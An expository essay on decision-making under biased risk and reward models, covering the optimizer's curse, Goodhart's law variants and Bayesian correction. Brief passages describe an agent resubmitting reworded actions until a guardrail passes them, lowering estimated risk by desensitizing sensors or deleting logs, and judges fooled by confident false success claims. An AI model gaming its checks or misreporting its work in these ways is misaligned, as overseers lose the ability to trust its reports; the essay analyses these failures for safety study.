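# How an agent should choose actions when its learned risk model has biased errors

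## What is a learned risk model, and when are its errors biased?

In decision theory and computer science, an agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a warehouse robot or a program that books flights for someone. To choose well, an agent needs to estimate what each action will lead to, and most agents learn to do this from data. A risk model is a learned function that estimates the probability or size of the harm from an action. A reward model is a learned function that estimates how good an action or an output is. The errors of both models can include noise, which averages to zero over repeated estimates, and bias, which averaging doesn't remove.

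### The setting

The standard mathematical model of such choices is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the world is in some state *s* and the agent takes an action *a*. The world then moves to a new state *s′* with probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), and the agent receives a reward, a number that is negative when things go badly. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The return is the sum of the rewards a policy collects, and the expected value is the average return, weighted by the probability of each outcome.

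An agent that knew the transition probabilities could in principle calculate the best policy. Real agents mostly don't know them. They learn an approximation, a world-model, from records of what followed past actions, and a risk model can sit on top of it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, show one way to compute the risk of an action:

risk(*s*, *a*) = Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × P(harm | *s′*)

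The sum runs over the possible next states. Each term is the probability of reaching a state multiplied by the probability that the state is harmful. Both factors are estimates, and either can be wrong. The world-model may give a dangerous state too little probability, or the harm function may give it too low a score. Bengio and colleagues want to use a cautious version of this sum as a guardrail that rejects any action whose risk exceeds a limit.

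Developers already build predictive guardrails for agents that run on large language models (LLMs). *DreamGuard* (2026) describes one that keeps a compact numerical summary of the run so far and predicts how a proposed action would change it. Before the action executes, the guardrail uses the predicted summary to estimate the immediate hazard and the risk of the run up to that point. Other guardrails use an LLM as the predictor. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven such predictors. Each received the agent's situation, a candidate action and, in most conditions, a list of safety rules. It returned a verdict (risky or not) and the rules it predicted the agent would break.

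### A choice between two actions

Suppose an agent can take a routine action, which always pays 1, or a novel action, which pays 2 if all goes well and costs 100 in a disaster. If the probability of disaster is *p*, the expected value of the novel action is

(1 − *p*) × 2 − *p* × 100 = 2 − 102*p*.

The novel action beats the routine one only if *p* is below 1/102, about 0.98%. Suppose the true *p* is 2%. The novel action is then worth 2 − 2.04 = −0.04, so the agent should choose the routine action. But the agent's risk model puts *p* at 0.1%, which makes the novel action appear to be worth 2 − 0.102 = 1.898. An agent that maximizes expected value therefore takes the novel action. Each time, it has a 2% chance of disaster and loses an average of 1.04 compared with the routine. The agent makes this mistake even though its arithmetic is correct, because the model's estimate of *p* is too low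 by a factor of twenty.

An error like this barely changes an ordinary accuracy score. If 2% of the records contain a disaster, a predictor that labels every action safe is right 98% of the time and misses every disaster. Zhao and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they tested their predictors on recorded runs of agents in digital workflows and simulated household tasks. Because most of the records were safe, a predictor could have good overall accuracy but poor recall, the share of truly risky actions it flags. When predicting more than one step ahead, several predictors had sharply lower recall but fairly stable accuracy.

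Predictors can also overstate risk. *SafePred* (2026), which presents a guardrail for computer-use agents, reports that open-weight models without extra training often classed reasonable exploration as high risk. If the true *p* were 0.1% and the estimate 2%, the agent in the example would keep to the routine and forgo 0.898 per decision. This average loss is nearly as large as 1.04, though it comes without disasters. An agent that always takes the option with the best estimate will tend to choose options whose estimates are too favorable, a pattern known as the optimizer's curse.

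### Chance in the world and ignorance about the model

The 2% in the example reflects chance, since even a perfect model could not predict which run will end in disaster. Uncertainty about whether the right figure is 2% or 0.1% comes from ignorance, and more knowledge could resolve it. Machine-learning researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) borrows an example from weather forecasting. A forecaster can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or she can give 20% as her best estimate but be very unsure of it because she lacks data.

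*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) argues that whether uncertainty is reducible depends heavily on what one defines as knowledge. For example, if a disaster happens only in wet weather, it looks random to an agent without a weather report, but an agent with one can partly predict it.

A Bayesian agent represents its uncertainty by assigning probabilities to candidate models, starting from a prior and shifting weight toward the models that predicted the data well. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a committee whose members hold different theories that all fit the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The committee can approve a harmful action if it averages its members' estimates of harm and the right member is in the minority. Using the highest estimate instead ensures that it doesn't underestimate the true risk, as long as the right member is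 on the committee.

That proviso is realizability, the strong assumption that the true model is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Suppose the agent considers only two values of *p*, 0.1% and 0.5%, while the truth is 2%. Records of the novel action will fit 0.5% better because it is closer to the truth, and the agent will become almost certain of it. The agent then values the novel action at 1.49, and further records only make it surer. More generally, Bengio and colleagues note that when the data are independent and the truth is missing from the hypotheses, belief converges on the hypotheses with the smallest relative entropy to the truth. Relative entropy measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

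Good predictions also don't remove the need to assume realizability. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses AIXI, a theoretical agent far larger than the environment it learns about. AIXI's prediction losses are bounded even without realizability, but the existing proofs that its actions are optimal require that assumption.

### Risk aversion, pessimism and robust planning

An agent can be cautious about chance or about its own model, and discussions of safe AI often run these together.

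Risk aversion means weighting bad outcomes by more than their probabilities. A risk-averse agent may turn down a gamble even when it knows the odds exactly. One form of risk aversion is to maximize conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome in the worst fraction of cases. Pessimism means valuing an action near the low end of the range that is plausible given the agent's uncertainty about its model. When the agent knows the odds, pessimism gives it no reason to depart from expected value.

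Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, express the difference through the placement of a utility function *U*, which converts returns into how much they matter. They use *U*(*x*) = e^(β*x*)/β, where a negative β makes the agent averse to risk. Write μ for a candidate MDP and *R* for the return:

- For aversion to chance, maximize the average over μ of E[*U*(*R*) | μ].
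- For aversion to model uncertainty, maximize the average over μ of *U*(E[*R* | μ]).

The formula for model uncertainty averages over the chance outcomes within each model before applying *U*, so only differences between models matter, and the resulting pessimism is a matter of degree.

In robust planning, the planner defines a model set, the models it treats as possible, and picks the policy whose worst result across the set is best. It uses no probabilities over models, so a very unlikely model in the set counts as much as any other.

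These approaches can choose different actions on the same evidence. Suppose the agent gives 97% probability to *p* = 0.1% and 3% to *p* = 2%. The novel action's expected value is then about 1.84, so an agent that maximizes expected value takes it. A pessimist who values actions at the fifth percentile of its belief also takes it, because *p* = 2% has only 3% probability and the fifth percentile is still 1.898. A robust planner with both models in its set compares the novel action's worst-case value of −0.04 with the routine's value of 1 and chooses the routine. A risk-averse agent takes the novel action if it treats the loss of 100 as though it were 300, but not if it treats the loss as 1,000. If the agent had never considered *p* = 2%, neither the pessimist nor the robust planner would have had any reason to avoid the novel action.

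### Noise, bias and shared error

Suppose developers train the risk model many times, each time on fresh data, and the estimates of *p* scatter around 2%, with 0.5% in one run and 3.5% in another. This scatter is noise, which can make a single estimate mislead the agent but averages out over many runs.

The same thing happens with AI judges. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 vision-language models as judges of whether a computer-using agent had completed its task. Rerunning a judge on the same records, with some randomness in its output, flipped 6–9% of its verdicts, while its overall accuracy stayed stable.

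Noise often arises because accidents are rare. If the true *p* is 2%, an agent with fifty records of the novel action has a 36% chance of having no record of a disaster. The observed frequency is right on average across many such data sets, but an agent usually has only one, and every model trained on it inherits the same sampling error. Retraining on the same records cannot average that error away, so for that agent the noise acts as a bias.

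Other errors persist across fresh data sets. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, split a model's expected error into chance, variance (the scatter of trained models around their average) and bias (the distance from that average to the truth). Bias arises when the truth lies outside the hypothesis space, as in the case where 2% was missing. It also arises from finite data and from regularization, which favors simpler functions so that a model doesn't just memorize its training examples. In one demonstration, they trained an ensemble, several neural networks for the same task, on a curve that swings rapidly at one end. The networks missed the true curve there but largely agreed with each other, so the usual measure of ignorance stayed low and the error was counted as extra chance. A model that smooths over rapid changes in this way can miss a small pocket of danger in a mostly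 safe range of actions.

In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2018) derive a condition under which the spread of an agent's beliefs reveals the bias. They define the model bias of a policy as the squared gap between its expected cost in the real system and in the model, summed over time steps. Computing this requires knowing the real system, so they assume that the truth is a random draw from the agent's belief. Expected bias then equals the spread of that belief. This assumption is stronger than realizability, because the truth must be both possible and typical under the agent's belief. An agent whose belief clusters tightly around 0.1% would therefore calculate a bias close to zero.

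*Can we trust our models?* (2026) disputes the broader pessimism of Jiménez and colleagues and argues that a suitably calibrated model can be trusted locally. It defines bias differently, but its theorem also implies that the spread of such a model's predictions cannot capture bias. On either account, a small spread is weak evidence that an estimate is correct.

How much a bias harms a choice depends on which actions it affects. A constant bias adds the same amount to the estimated value of every action, so it doesn't change their ranking. In the example, the agent overestimates the novel action's value by 1.938. If it overestimated the routine action's value by the same amount, the estimates would be 2.938 for the routine action and 1.898 for the novel one, and the agent would correctly choose the routine action. A reward model has this kind of bias if it omits a running cost common to all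 actions, such as electricity. A constant bias can still cause a wrong decision when the agent compares an estimate with a fixed number, such as a guardrail's risk limit, because the bias affects only one side of the comparison.

Bias that varies between actions can reverse their ranking. Suppose the novel action leads to disaster one time in ten in wet weather and never in dry weather. The agent will work where one day in five is wet, so the true *p* is 2%. Its training records come from a place where one day in a hundred was wet, and they don't include the weather. A model that fits these records perfectly estimates *p* at 0.1%, and a million more records from the same place would not change that estimate. The routine action is safe in any weather, so the model estimates its risk correctly and underestimates only the risk of the novel action.

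A model can have such a bias even when its estimates are correct on average. Suppose it assigns a 0.1% risk to each of twenty actions, but nineteen are harmless and one has a true risk of 2%. The average true risk is exactly 0.1%, so the model is perfectly calibrated on this group, meaning that its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies, yet it underestimates the risk of the one dangerous action by a factor of twenty.

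Reward models have biases that vary in the same way. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes how they often give long answers high scores regardless of helpfulness and can favor exclamation marks.

Several models have a shared error when they have the same bias, so they agree and are all wrong. Ten models trained on the dry-weather records will all put *p* near 0.1%. Labels can also cause shared errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) examines how the state of the people who rate responses for reward-model training shifts their judgments. It argues that the shift is in a consistent direction on certain kinds of prompt, and that raters who work under the same conditions can share it. Neural networks often learn well despite random mistakes in labels, but a reward model is likely to learn a consistent bias.

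All 27 judges that Sun and colleagues tested had a blind spot of this kind. Each judge's most common mistake was to accept an incomplete task as a success, and wrongful acceptances outnumbered wrongful rejections three to one. The judges relied heavily on the agent's written account. Removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions flipped 22.7% of the verdicts, while changing the screenshots flipped 5–7%. A failed run that ends with a confident claim of success therefore tends to pass. A reward model trained on one such judge's labels would learn the same leniency.

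Using models from different companies offers only limited protection against shared errors. Kim and colleagues (2025), cited in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), compared more than 350 language models and found substantial dependence between the models' errors. A different architecture or provider did not guarantee independent failures. An agent that takes agreement as a sign of accuracy would therefore be more confident in the novel action with ten such models than with one.

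## Why does searching for the best action find the model's errors?

When an agent compares thirty actions, its model's estimate for any of them can be wrong. An error in an action's favor makes the agent more likely to choose that action, so the chosen action's estimate is more likely than the others to contain such an error. Noise alone is enough to cause this, and bias makes it worse.

### The optimizer's curse

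*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies what happens when analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. It defines an option's true value as the figure the analysts would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. Even if the estimates are unbiased, someone who always takes the recommended option will on average get less value than was estimated.

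Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let *k* be the option with the highest estimate and *m* the option that is truly best. Write *V* for an estimate and *t* for a true value. Then

*V*ₖ − *t*ₖ ≥ *V*ₘ − *t*ₖ ≥ *V*ₘ − *t*ₘ.

The left-hand inequality holds because *V*ₖ is the highest estimate, and the right-hand one because *t*ₘ is the highest true value. The last expression is the error in the estimate of one fixed option, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the disappointment, *V*ₖ − *t*ₖ, averages zero or more. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds that this average is positive unless the agent is certain to pick the best option.

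Unbiased estimates can still mislead on average, because they are unbiased only for an option that the agent names in advance. When the agent instead picks the option with the best estimate, the errors help determine which option it picks.

The effect is large even with few options. Suppose three options have the same true value and each estimate has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be too high by 0.85 on average. The average error is 0.56 with two options, 1.54 with ten, and about 2 with thirty, the last figure coming from a textbook passage in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. These errors scale with the noise, so if the standard deviation is $1,000, the highest of three estimates will be too high by $850 on average.

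Options of equal value are the worst case, because only error separates their estimates. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, but a mistake in the simulation made the disappointment look much too small. They published corrected figures in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), although the old ones still circulate, for instance in Ben-Haim's notes.

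| Separation Δ | Disappointment, 2006 paper | Disappointment, corrected | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

At a separation of 1.0, the agent picks the best option nearly three times out of four but still expects 0.54 too much on average. The curse mostly disappears only when the options differ by about twice the noise. From the uncorrected figures, we would conclude that a difference equal to the noise was enough.

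The errors also need to differ between options. Suppose two options have equal true values, and each estimate is too high or too low by the same amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, the agent picks an overestimate 75% of the time, because it does so whenever at least one estimate is too high. If the errors are always the same, it picks an overestimate only half the time, and the curse disappears. Like a constant bias, shared errors don't change the ranking. Smith and Winkler expected positively correlated errors to be common. For example, the estimates for several ways of developing an oil field may all rest on the same guess about how much oil is there.

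### The lowest estimated risk

An agent that minimizes risk picks the action with the lowest estimated risk, so it favors actions whose risk the model underestimates. If three actions are equally risky and each estimate has noise with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest estimate is on average 0.85 below the true risk. A reader's comment on the blog post *The optimizer's curse* describes the same pattern in contract bidding, where the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost and is likely to lose money.

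In the two-action example, the novel action is worth taking only if its probability of disaster is below 0.98%. Suppose the agent can now choose from many novel actions, all with the same payoffs and a true risk of 2%, so it should reject them all. Its risk estimates are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The estimate for any single novel action falls below 0.98% about 2% of the time. The chance that at least one estimate does so is about 19% with ten novel actions, 47% with thirty and 88% with a hundred. Whenever this happens, the agent takes a novel action that is worse than the routine one by 1.04 on average. The risk model is equally accurate in all of these cases, so the chance of a mistake rises only because there are more actions.

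A guardrail with a fixed risk limit has the same problem if the agent can retry. An agent that rewords a rejected action and resubmits it until it passes is searching for a low risk estimate, even if nobody designed it to.

### Why poorly understood actions win too often

*The optimizer's curse* points out that if all the estimates are equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate can still be the best choice, even though the agent expects too much from it. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated an evaluator who ranks thirty charities by lives saved per million dollars. The true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives and the errors a standard deviation of 50. The evaluator typically overestimated the top-ranked charity by about 50 lives, but that charity was the best of the thirty in just over half of the runs.

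Choosing the highest estimate works even less well when some estimates are noisier than others. titotal next made the errors four times as large for half the charities, while drawing their true effects from the same distribution as before. One of these "speculative" charities ranked first in 93% of the runs, and it was usually the wrong choice. An evaluator who ignored the speculative charities would have saved nearly twice as many lives. These charities were no worse on average, but their estimates carried less information, so ranking by those estimates was a less reliable way to find the good ones.

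An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value can choose a much worse action because its estimate is noisier. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article about a term coined by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives an example with five good actions, each worth 10, and five bad ones, each worth −20. The estimates have a standard deviation of 2 for the good actions and 100 for the bad ones. The highest of five estimates is on average 1.16 standard deviations too high, so it averages about 12 among the good actions and 96 among the bad ones. The agent will choose a bad action about 90% of the time.

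An agent usually has many records of its routine actions and few of its novel ones, so its risk model's estimates for novel actions tend to have larger errors in both directions. When the agent searches for low-risk actions, it passes over those whose risk the model overestimates, which does no direct harm but may mean missing something good, and it acts on the underestimates. The search can therefore favor the actions about which the model has the least data. One remedy is to shrink each estimate toward a prior expectation, and to shrink the noisier estimates more if the agent knows which they are.

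An agent can select for errors without comparing an explicit list of options. *Goodhart's Curse* notes that gradient ascent, which adjusts a plan step by step to raise its estimated value, also moves toward plans whose value is overestimated. The same selection can occur while an agent is learning. In Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the agent updates its estimate for an action partly from the highest estimate among the actions available next. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* explains that this update is too high on average even if every current estimate is unbiased. The agent then uses the inflated estimate in later updates.

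### When the errors are biases

So far we have assumed that each estimate is right on average, which is optimistic. A model may instead have a different bias for each action, with estimates too high for some and too low for others. Within a single search, bias has the same effect as noise, because the agent tends to pick an action that the bias makes look better than it is. But if the developers try to fix the problem by averaging more estimates from the same model, they reduce the noise and leave the bias unchanged.

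In the example of three options with equal true value, each estimate has noise with a standard deviation of 1. If each option also has a fixed bias, and these biases have a standard deviation of 1 across options, the combined error has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, and the average disappointment is 0.85 × 1.41 = 1.20. If the agent averages a hundred independent estimates of each option, the noise shrinks to a tenth and the average disappointment falls to 0.85. More estimates will barely reduce it further, because nearly all the remaining error is bias.

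Checking the choice with a second set of estimates has the same limitation. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that if an agent picks an option with one set of unbiased estimates and values it with another, independent set, the second valuation is right on average. The errors that got the option chosen do not carry over to the second set. Machine-learning developers rely on this when they set aside test data that they don't use to choose between models. This method corrects for noise, but if both sets of estimates come from models trained on the same dry-weather records, the second set will repeat the underestimate that got the novel action chosen.

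### A screening example

Suppose an agent uses its risk model to filter out dangerous actions, then picks the best of the rest. Of 1,000 possible actions, 50 are dangerous. The model misses 10% of the dangerous ones and raises no false alarms, so the agent rejects 45 actions and keeps 955, including 5 that are dangerous. The model has classified 99.5% of the actions correctly.

If the agent picks at random from the actions that pass, the chance of picking a dangerous one is 5 in 955, or about 0.5%. Without the filter it would be 5%, so the filter cuts the risk almost tenfold.

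The agent picks the action with the highest estimated payoff rather than a random one, so its chance of choosing a missed danger depends on how payoff relates to danger. If they are unrelated, the chance is still 0.5%. If the five missed dangers have the highest estimated payoffs, the agent is certain to choose one of them.

That assumption is extreme, but the two can be linked for ordinary reasons. A warehouse robot's fastest route may run through a loading bay because everyone else avoids the forklifts there. If the risk model has no data on forklifts, the route will look both fast and safe. The opposite link is also possible. If dangerous actions tended to have low estimated payoffs, searching would be safer than picking at random.

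The agent also picks dangerous actions more often when it compares more actions. If the missed dangers still look most profitable, but the agent compares only a random sample of the actions that pass the filter, it picks a dangerous one about 5% of the time with a sample of 10, 43% with 100, and 98% with 500. Testing the filter with random actions or a weak search would therefore greatly underestimate how often the agent picks a dangerous action with a strong search.

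A more accurate risk model does not necessarily make the agent's choice safer. If the model missed only one of the 50 dangerous actions, a random choice among the actions that pass would be dangerous about 0.1% of the time. But an agent that compared them all would still choose the dangerous action every time if it had the highest estimated payoff.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Here the measure is the model's estimate, and the goal is an action's true value or safety. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a measure can break its relationship to the goal.

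Regressional Goodhart is the form of Goodhart's law that noise alone can produce. If the measure equals the goal plus noise, selecting for high values of the measure also selects for high noise. The optimizer's curse is one example. Manheim and Garrabrant consider regressional Goodhart unavoidable for any inexact measure.

Overestimating the chosen action's value does not necessarily make the choice worse. Suppose true values and noise are independent and normally distributed around zero with equal spread. An option with an estimate of 4 has an average true value of 2, and one with an estimate of 10 has an average true value of 5. The agent gets half the value it expects on average, but options with higher estimates are still better on average. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to an earlier version of these categories, objects that the original law doesn't seem to be about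 this form, and that a definition which includes it becomes very broad. The objection seems fair in the normally distributed case, since the estimate is still a useful guide to choice.

A very high estimate is less convincing when errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than in a normal distribution. The estimate may be almost entirely error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that Goodhart's law depends critically on the tail of the gap between the goal and the measure being optimized. They call the law weak if further optimization is useless for the goal and strong if it is harmful.

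The error's relationship to the true value matters as well as its tail. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) allows the error to depend on the true value. In one of its examples, large errors tend to occur where the true value is low, which leads to the strong form of the law. A lighter tail doesn't simply fix the problem in that setting, because a large error of a given size then comes with an even lower true value on average. The screening example is similar because all of the risk model's errors are on dangerous actions.

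Extremal Goodhart does need bias, but the bias may be tiny everywhere the agent has data. It occurs when selection leads the agent to situations outside that data, where the relationship between measure and goal is different. Manheim and Garrabrant give the case of a model that is too simple because it leaves out terms that are small in the observed range and large outside it. Suppose a delivery robot's true accident risk, in percent per trip, is 0.1*v* + 0.01*v*³, where *v* is its speed in meters per second. All its records come from speeds up to 1, where a straight line with a slope of about 0.106 fits almost perfectly. At a speed of 5, the line predicts a risk of 0.53%, but the true risk is 1.75%. If the robot's limit is 0.98%, as in the two-action example, a search for faster deliveries will take it past the limit while the predicted risk is still below it. Testing the model on more records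 from slow trips would not reveal the problem.

The relationship can also change abruptly outside the observed range, even if the model is exactly right within it. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that may read too low in winds stronger than the gauges were built for. Anyone who relied on the readings would underestimate the damage from the strongest winds.

In causal Goodhart, the agent's own interventions can cause errors even when the data has no noise and the model was right about the relationship before the agent acted. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a developer who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills, which then slow the wind. Acting on the model's predictions makes them biased, and more data from before the windmills were built would not help.

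Searching for the best action can find the model's errors in several ways. Suppose a warehouse robot's risk model estimates the danger of a collision from the near misses in the robot's log. Crowded aisles cause both near misses and collisions, so working only at night, when the aisles are less crowded, will reduce both. This makes the robot safer, though the log may then be a poorer guide to the remaining danger. Making the proximity sensor less sensitive or deleting log entries would lower the estimated risk without reducing the danger.

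Adversarial Goodhart involves someone else with different goals. Fraudsters who learn which features a flight-booking agent's risk model treats as signs of safety can build those features into a fake ticket site. In other cases, the people who rely on a measure give others a reason to game it. In the standard example, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people began to breed them. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that this category is too broad to be very useful. It does overlap with the others, since Manheim and Garrabrant themselves describe adversaries who worsen regressional effects, create extremal ones or intervene causally.

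An adversary can exploit a chance error in one trained model, even if other training runs wouldn't produce the same error. Once the adversary finds it, every fake site can use it for as long as the developers leave the model unchanged.

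## Can Bayesian correction remove the bias?

Smith and Winkler diagnosed the optimizer's curse and proposed a remedy, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". The agent uses Bayes' rule to combine each option's estimated value with what it expected such options to be worth, then ranks the options by the results. This correction removes the average disappointment if the agent is right about how its own errors behave, but an agent whose model has a bias it doesn't know about is wrong about them.

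### Shrinking the estimates

The simplest version assumes normal distributions. The agent's prior for an action's true value *t* has mean *m* and variance τ². Its estimate *V* equals *t* plus noise with variance σ². The corrected estimate is then

*m* + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (*V* − *m*).

The fraction is between 0 and 1, so the correction pulls *V* toward *m*. Statisticians call this shrinkage. The estimate barely moves if the noise is small compared with the spread of true values, and ends up close to *m* if the noise is large.

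Suppose an agent compares three actions, with *m* = 0 and τ = σ = 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 1.20, but the true value of that action averages only 0.60. Since the fraction is one half, the corrected estimate also averages 0.60, which removes the average disappointment.

Corrected estimates stay right on average even after the agent uses them to choose an action. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the correction only produces a new batch of estimates, which leaves the agent with the same problem. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) gives the mathematics that answers this objection. The raw estimate is right on average for a given true value, while the corrected estimate is right on average for a given raw estimate. In the example, actions with a raw estimate of 2 have an average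 true value of 1, so their corrected estimate is 1. The agent needs the second property because it knows its estimates but not the true values. Its choice doesn't affect that property because it chooses by looking only at the estimates.

If all the actions have the same prior and equally noisy estimates, the correction leaves their order unchanged, so it matters only when the agent compares them with something else, such as a safe action of known value. If the noise is unequal, the order can change. Another reader of the same essay imagined boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents. One box is labeled 50, which is exact. The labels on nine others are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest is 60, on a box that holds 45. If the agent expects a box to hold about 45 coins, with a standard deviation of 5, it should correct the 60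 to about 49 and take the box labeled 50.

The correction can make a correct estimate worse if the prior is wrong. Suppose that in the two-action example the agent correctly estimates the novel action's probability of disaster at 2%, with noise of 0.5 percentage points. Its prior comes from the dry-weather records and has a mean of 0.1% and a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points. The correction keeps only 0.2 of the gap between the prior mean and the estimate, so the corrected estimate is 0.48%. That is below the break-even point of 0.98%, so the agent takes the novel action, which it would have avoided had it used its original estimate.

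### Adding a bias to the model

Now let the estimate contain a bias *b*, so that *V* = *t* + *b* + noise. An agent that knows *b* can subtract it first:

*m* + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (*V* − *b* − *m*).

An agent that ignores *b* gets a result that is too high by *b* times the fraction. Shrinkage therefore removes part of the bias by accident, but it removes less as the noise falls. With τ = σ = 1, half the bias remains. If the agent averages a hundred estimates that share the bias, 99% of it remains, because averaging removes most of the noise and the agent then shrinks the result very little.

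Suppose two actions, A and B, have estimates of 1.0 and 1.6, again with *m* = 0 and τ = σ = 1.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Corrected, ignoring any bias | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Corrected, if *b* = 1 for both | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Corrected, if *b* = 0 for A and 1 for B | 0.5 | 0.3 |

If both estimates have a bias of 1, B is better than A whether or not the agent knows about the bias. But if a safe action known to be worth 0.4 is also available, an agent that ignores the bias will wrongly choose B instead of the safe action, because B appears to be worth 0.8. If only B's estimate has the bias, the agent also ranks A and B in the wrong order. It values B at 0.8 and A at 0.5, but correcting for the bias lowers B's value to 0.3.

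A constant bias leaves the ranking unchanged only if the agent shrinks every estimate equally. If it keeps four fifths of one estimate and one fifth of another, a bias of 1 in both adds 0.8 to the first and 0.2 to the second.

An agent rarely knows *b*, but it can have a belief about it. If that belief is normal with mean *c* and variance ω², and is independent of the true value, the corrected estimate becomes

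*m* + τ²/(τ² + σ² + ω²) × (*V* − *c* − *m*).

Suppose the agent suspects that B's estimate has a bias, with a standard deviation of 1, but has no idea of its direction, so *c* = 0. B then gets 0.53, still slightly more than A, so the suspicion doesn't change the agent's choice. If the agent has a rough idea of the direction and expects an upward bias of 0.5, B gets 0.37 and the agent chooses A.

An agent can't separate the real value *t* from the bias *b* by collecting more estimates from the same model, because it can learn only their sum, *t* + *b*, from them. How it divides a high estimate between the two depends on its prior for each, and it needs other evidence, such as the outcomes of similar actions, to check those priors.

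### Does uncertainty over many models help?

An agent could spread its belief over many candidate models and maximize the average across them, rather than estimate a single bias. In 2019, the AI safety researchers Stuart Armstrong and Abram Demski disagreed about how much this helps when reward models estimate a utility function, which scores how good outcomes are.

Armstrong (2019) argued in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* that an agent which properly accounts for all the uncertainty about its goal no longer has a Goodhart problem. In one of his examples, a robot crosses a room full of objects, some of which people value. People first estimate that one object in twelve matters. After some breakages they raise the estimate to one in nine, and later to one in six, where they stop, although the true share is one in three. The robot sees that people keep underestimating,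 so it raises its own estimate to one in three. It has learned the size of the bias from a record of corrections, which is the kind of evidence that the formula above lacked.

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski (2019) responded that a weighted mixture of somewhat wrong functions is just another somewhat wrong function. The mixture may withstand more optimization before it fails, but he saw no reason to expect a difference in kind. He also withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning beats regressional Goodhart, the form of Goodhart's law that noise alone can produce.

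Demski's reason is that a Bayesian agent never expects disappointment under its own prior, but an observer might still predict it after noticing that the agent's estimates are always too high. The estimates can stay too high even as the agent updates on the same observations. He would rather require calibration directly, so that nobody can improve the estimates by systematically adjusting them up or down. A Bayesian agent can be calibrated if one of its hypotheses is true, but that is the realizability assumption again. Calibrated learning guarantees good estimates only eventually, so extreme cases that the agent has rarely met remain a concern.

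Demski accepts that an agent can do no better than maximize expected value under its best account of its uncertainty, provided that the truth is drawn from the agent's distribution or the distribution captures someone's exact beliefs. He doubts that any real system will meet either condition. A real system will have a prior that its designers hope is good enough, perhaps because it is broad and gives the true utility function a reasonable weight.

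An agent may choose a worthless action even when the true function has a reasonable weight. Suppose every candidate is scaled from 0 to 1 and the true one has a weight of 0.4. An action that scores 0 on the true function and 1 on all the others has a weighted average of 0.6, so the agent prefers it to an action that scores 0.55 on every function. Demski initially concludes that the true function needs a weight above one half to be sure of any consideration. He adds that the real situation should be better than this worst case, because plausible candidates got their weight by fitting the same evidence and so tend to agree with each other.

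Armstrong agreed in a reply in the comments that realizability is necessary, but he defines the right utility function as the output of a specified process for constructing it from human preferences. That function is then among the candidates by definition, provided the set of candidates is large enough. He added that the agent doesn't need to foresee every future problem, as long as it would recognize one as a problem when it arrived.

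His third reply was that the one-half threshold holds only if the true utility is roughly linear in resources. Suppose an agent divides a budget between two goods. It gives a weight of 0.4 to the true utility function, which values only the first good, and 0.6 to another, which values only the second. If each utility is proportional to the amount of the good it values, the agent spends the whole budget on the second good. If each is the logarithm of that amount, losing the last of a good is a catastrophe, so the agent spends 40% on the first. Even with a weight of 0.01, the first good would still get 1% of the budget. Armstrong thinks human values involve similarly steep losses, and that an agent must be told this to have any chance against Goodhart's law.

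*When Goodharting Is Optimal* (2020) extends this idea with an example. A robot gives 50.1% probability to a reward function that rewards each turn spent in the left square and 49.9% to one that rewards each turn spent in the right square. The robot maximizes expected reward by staying on the left forever. This is the best policy given those two functions, even though it looks like Goodhart's law at work. The essay argues that if we dislike the result, it's because we know something about the reward that we left out.

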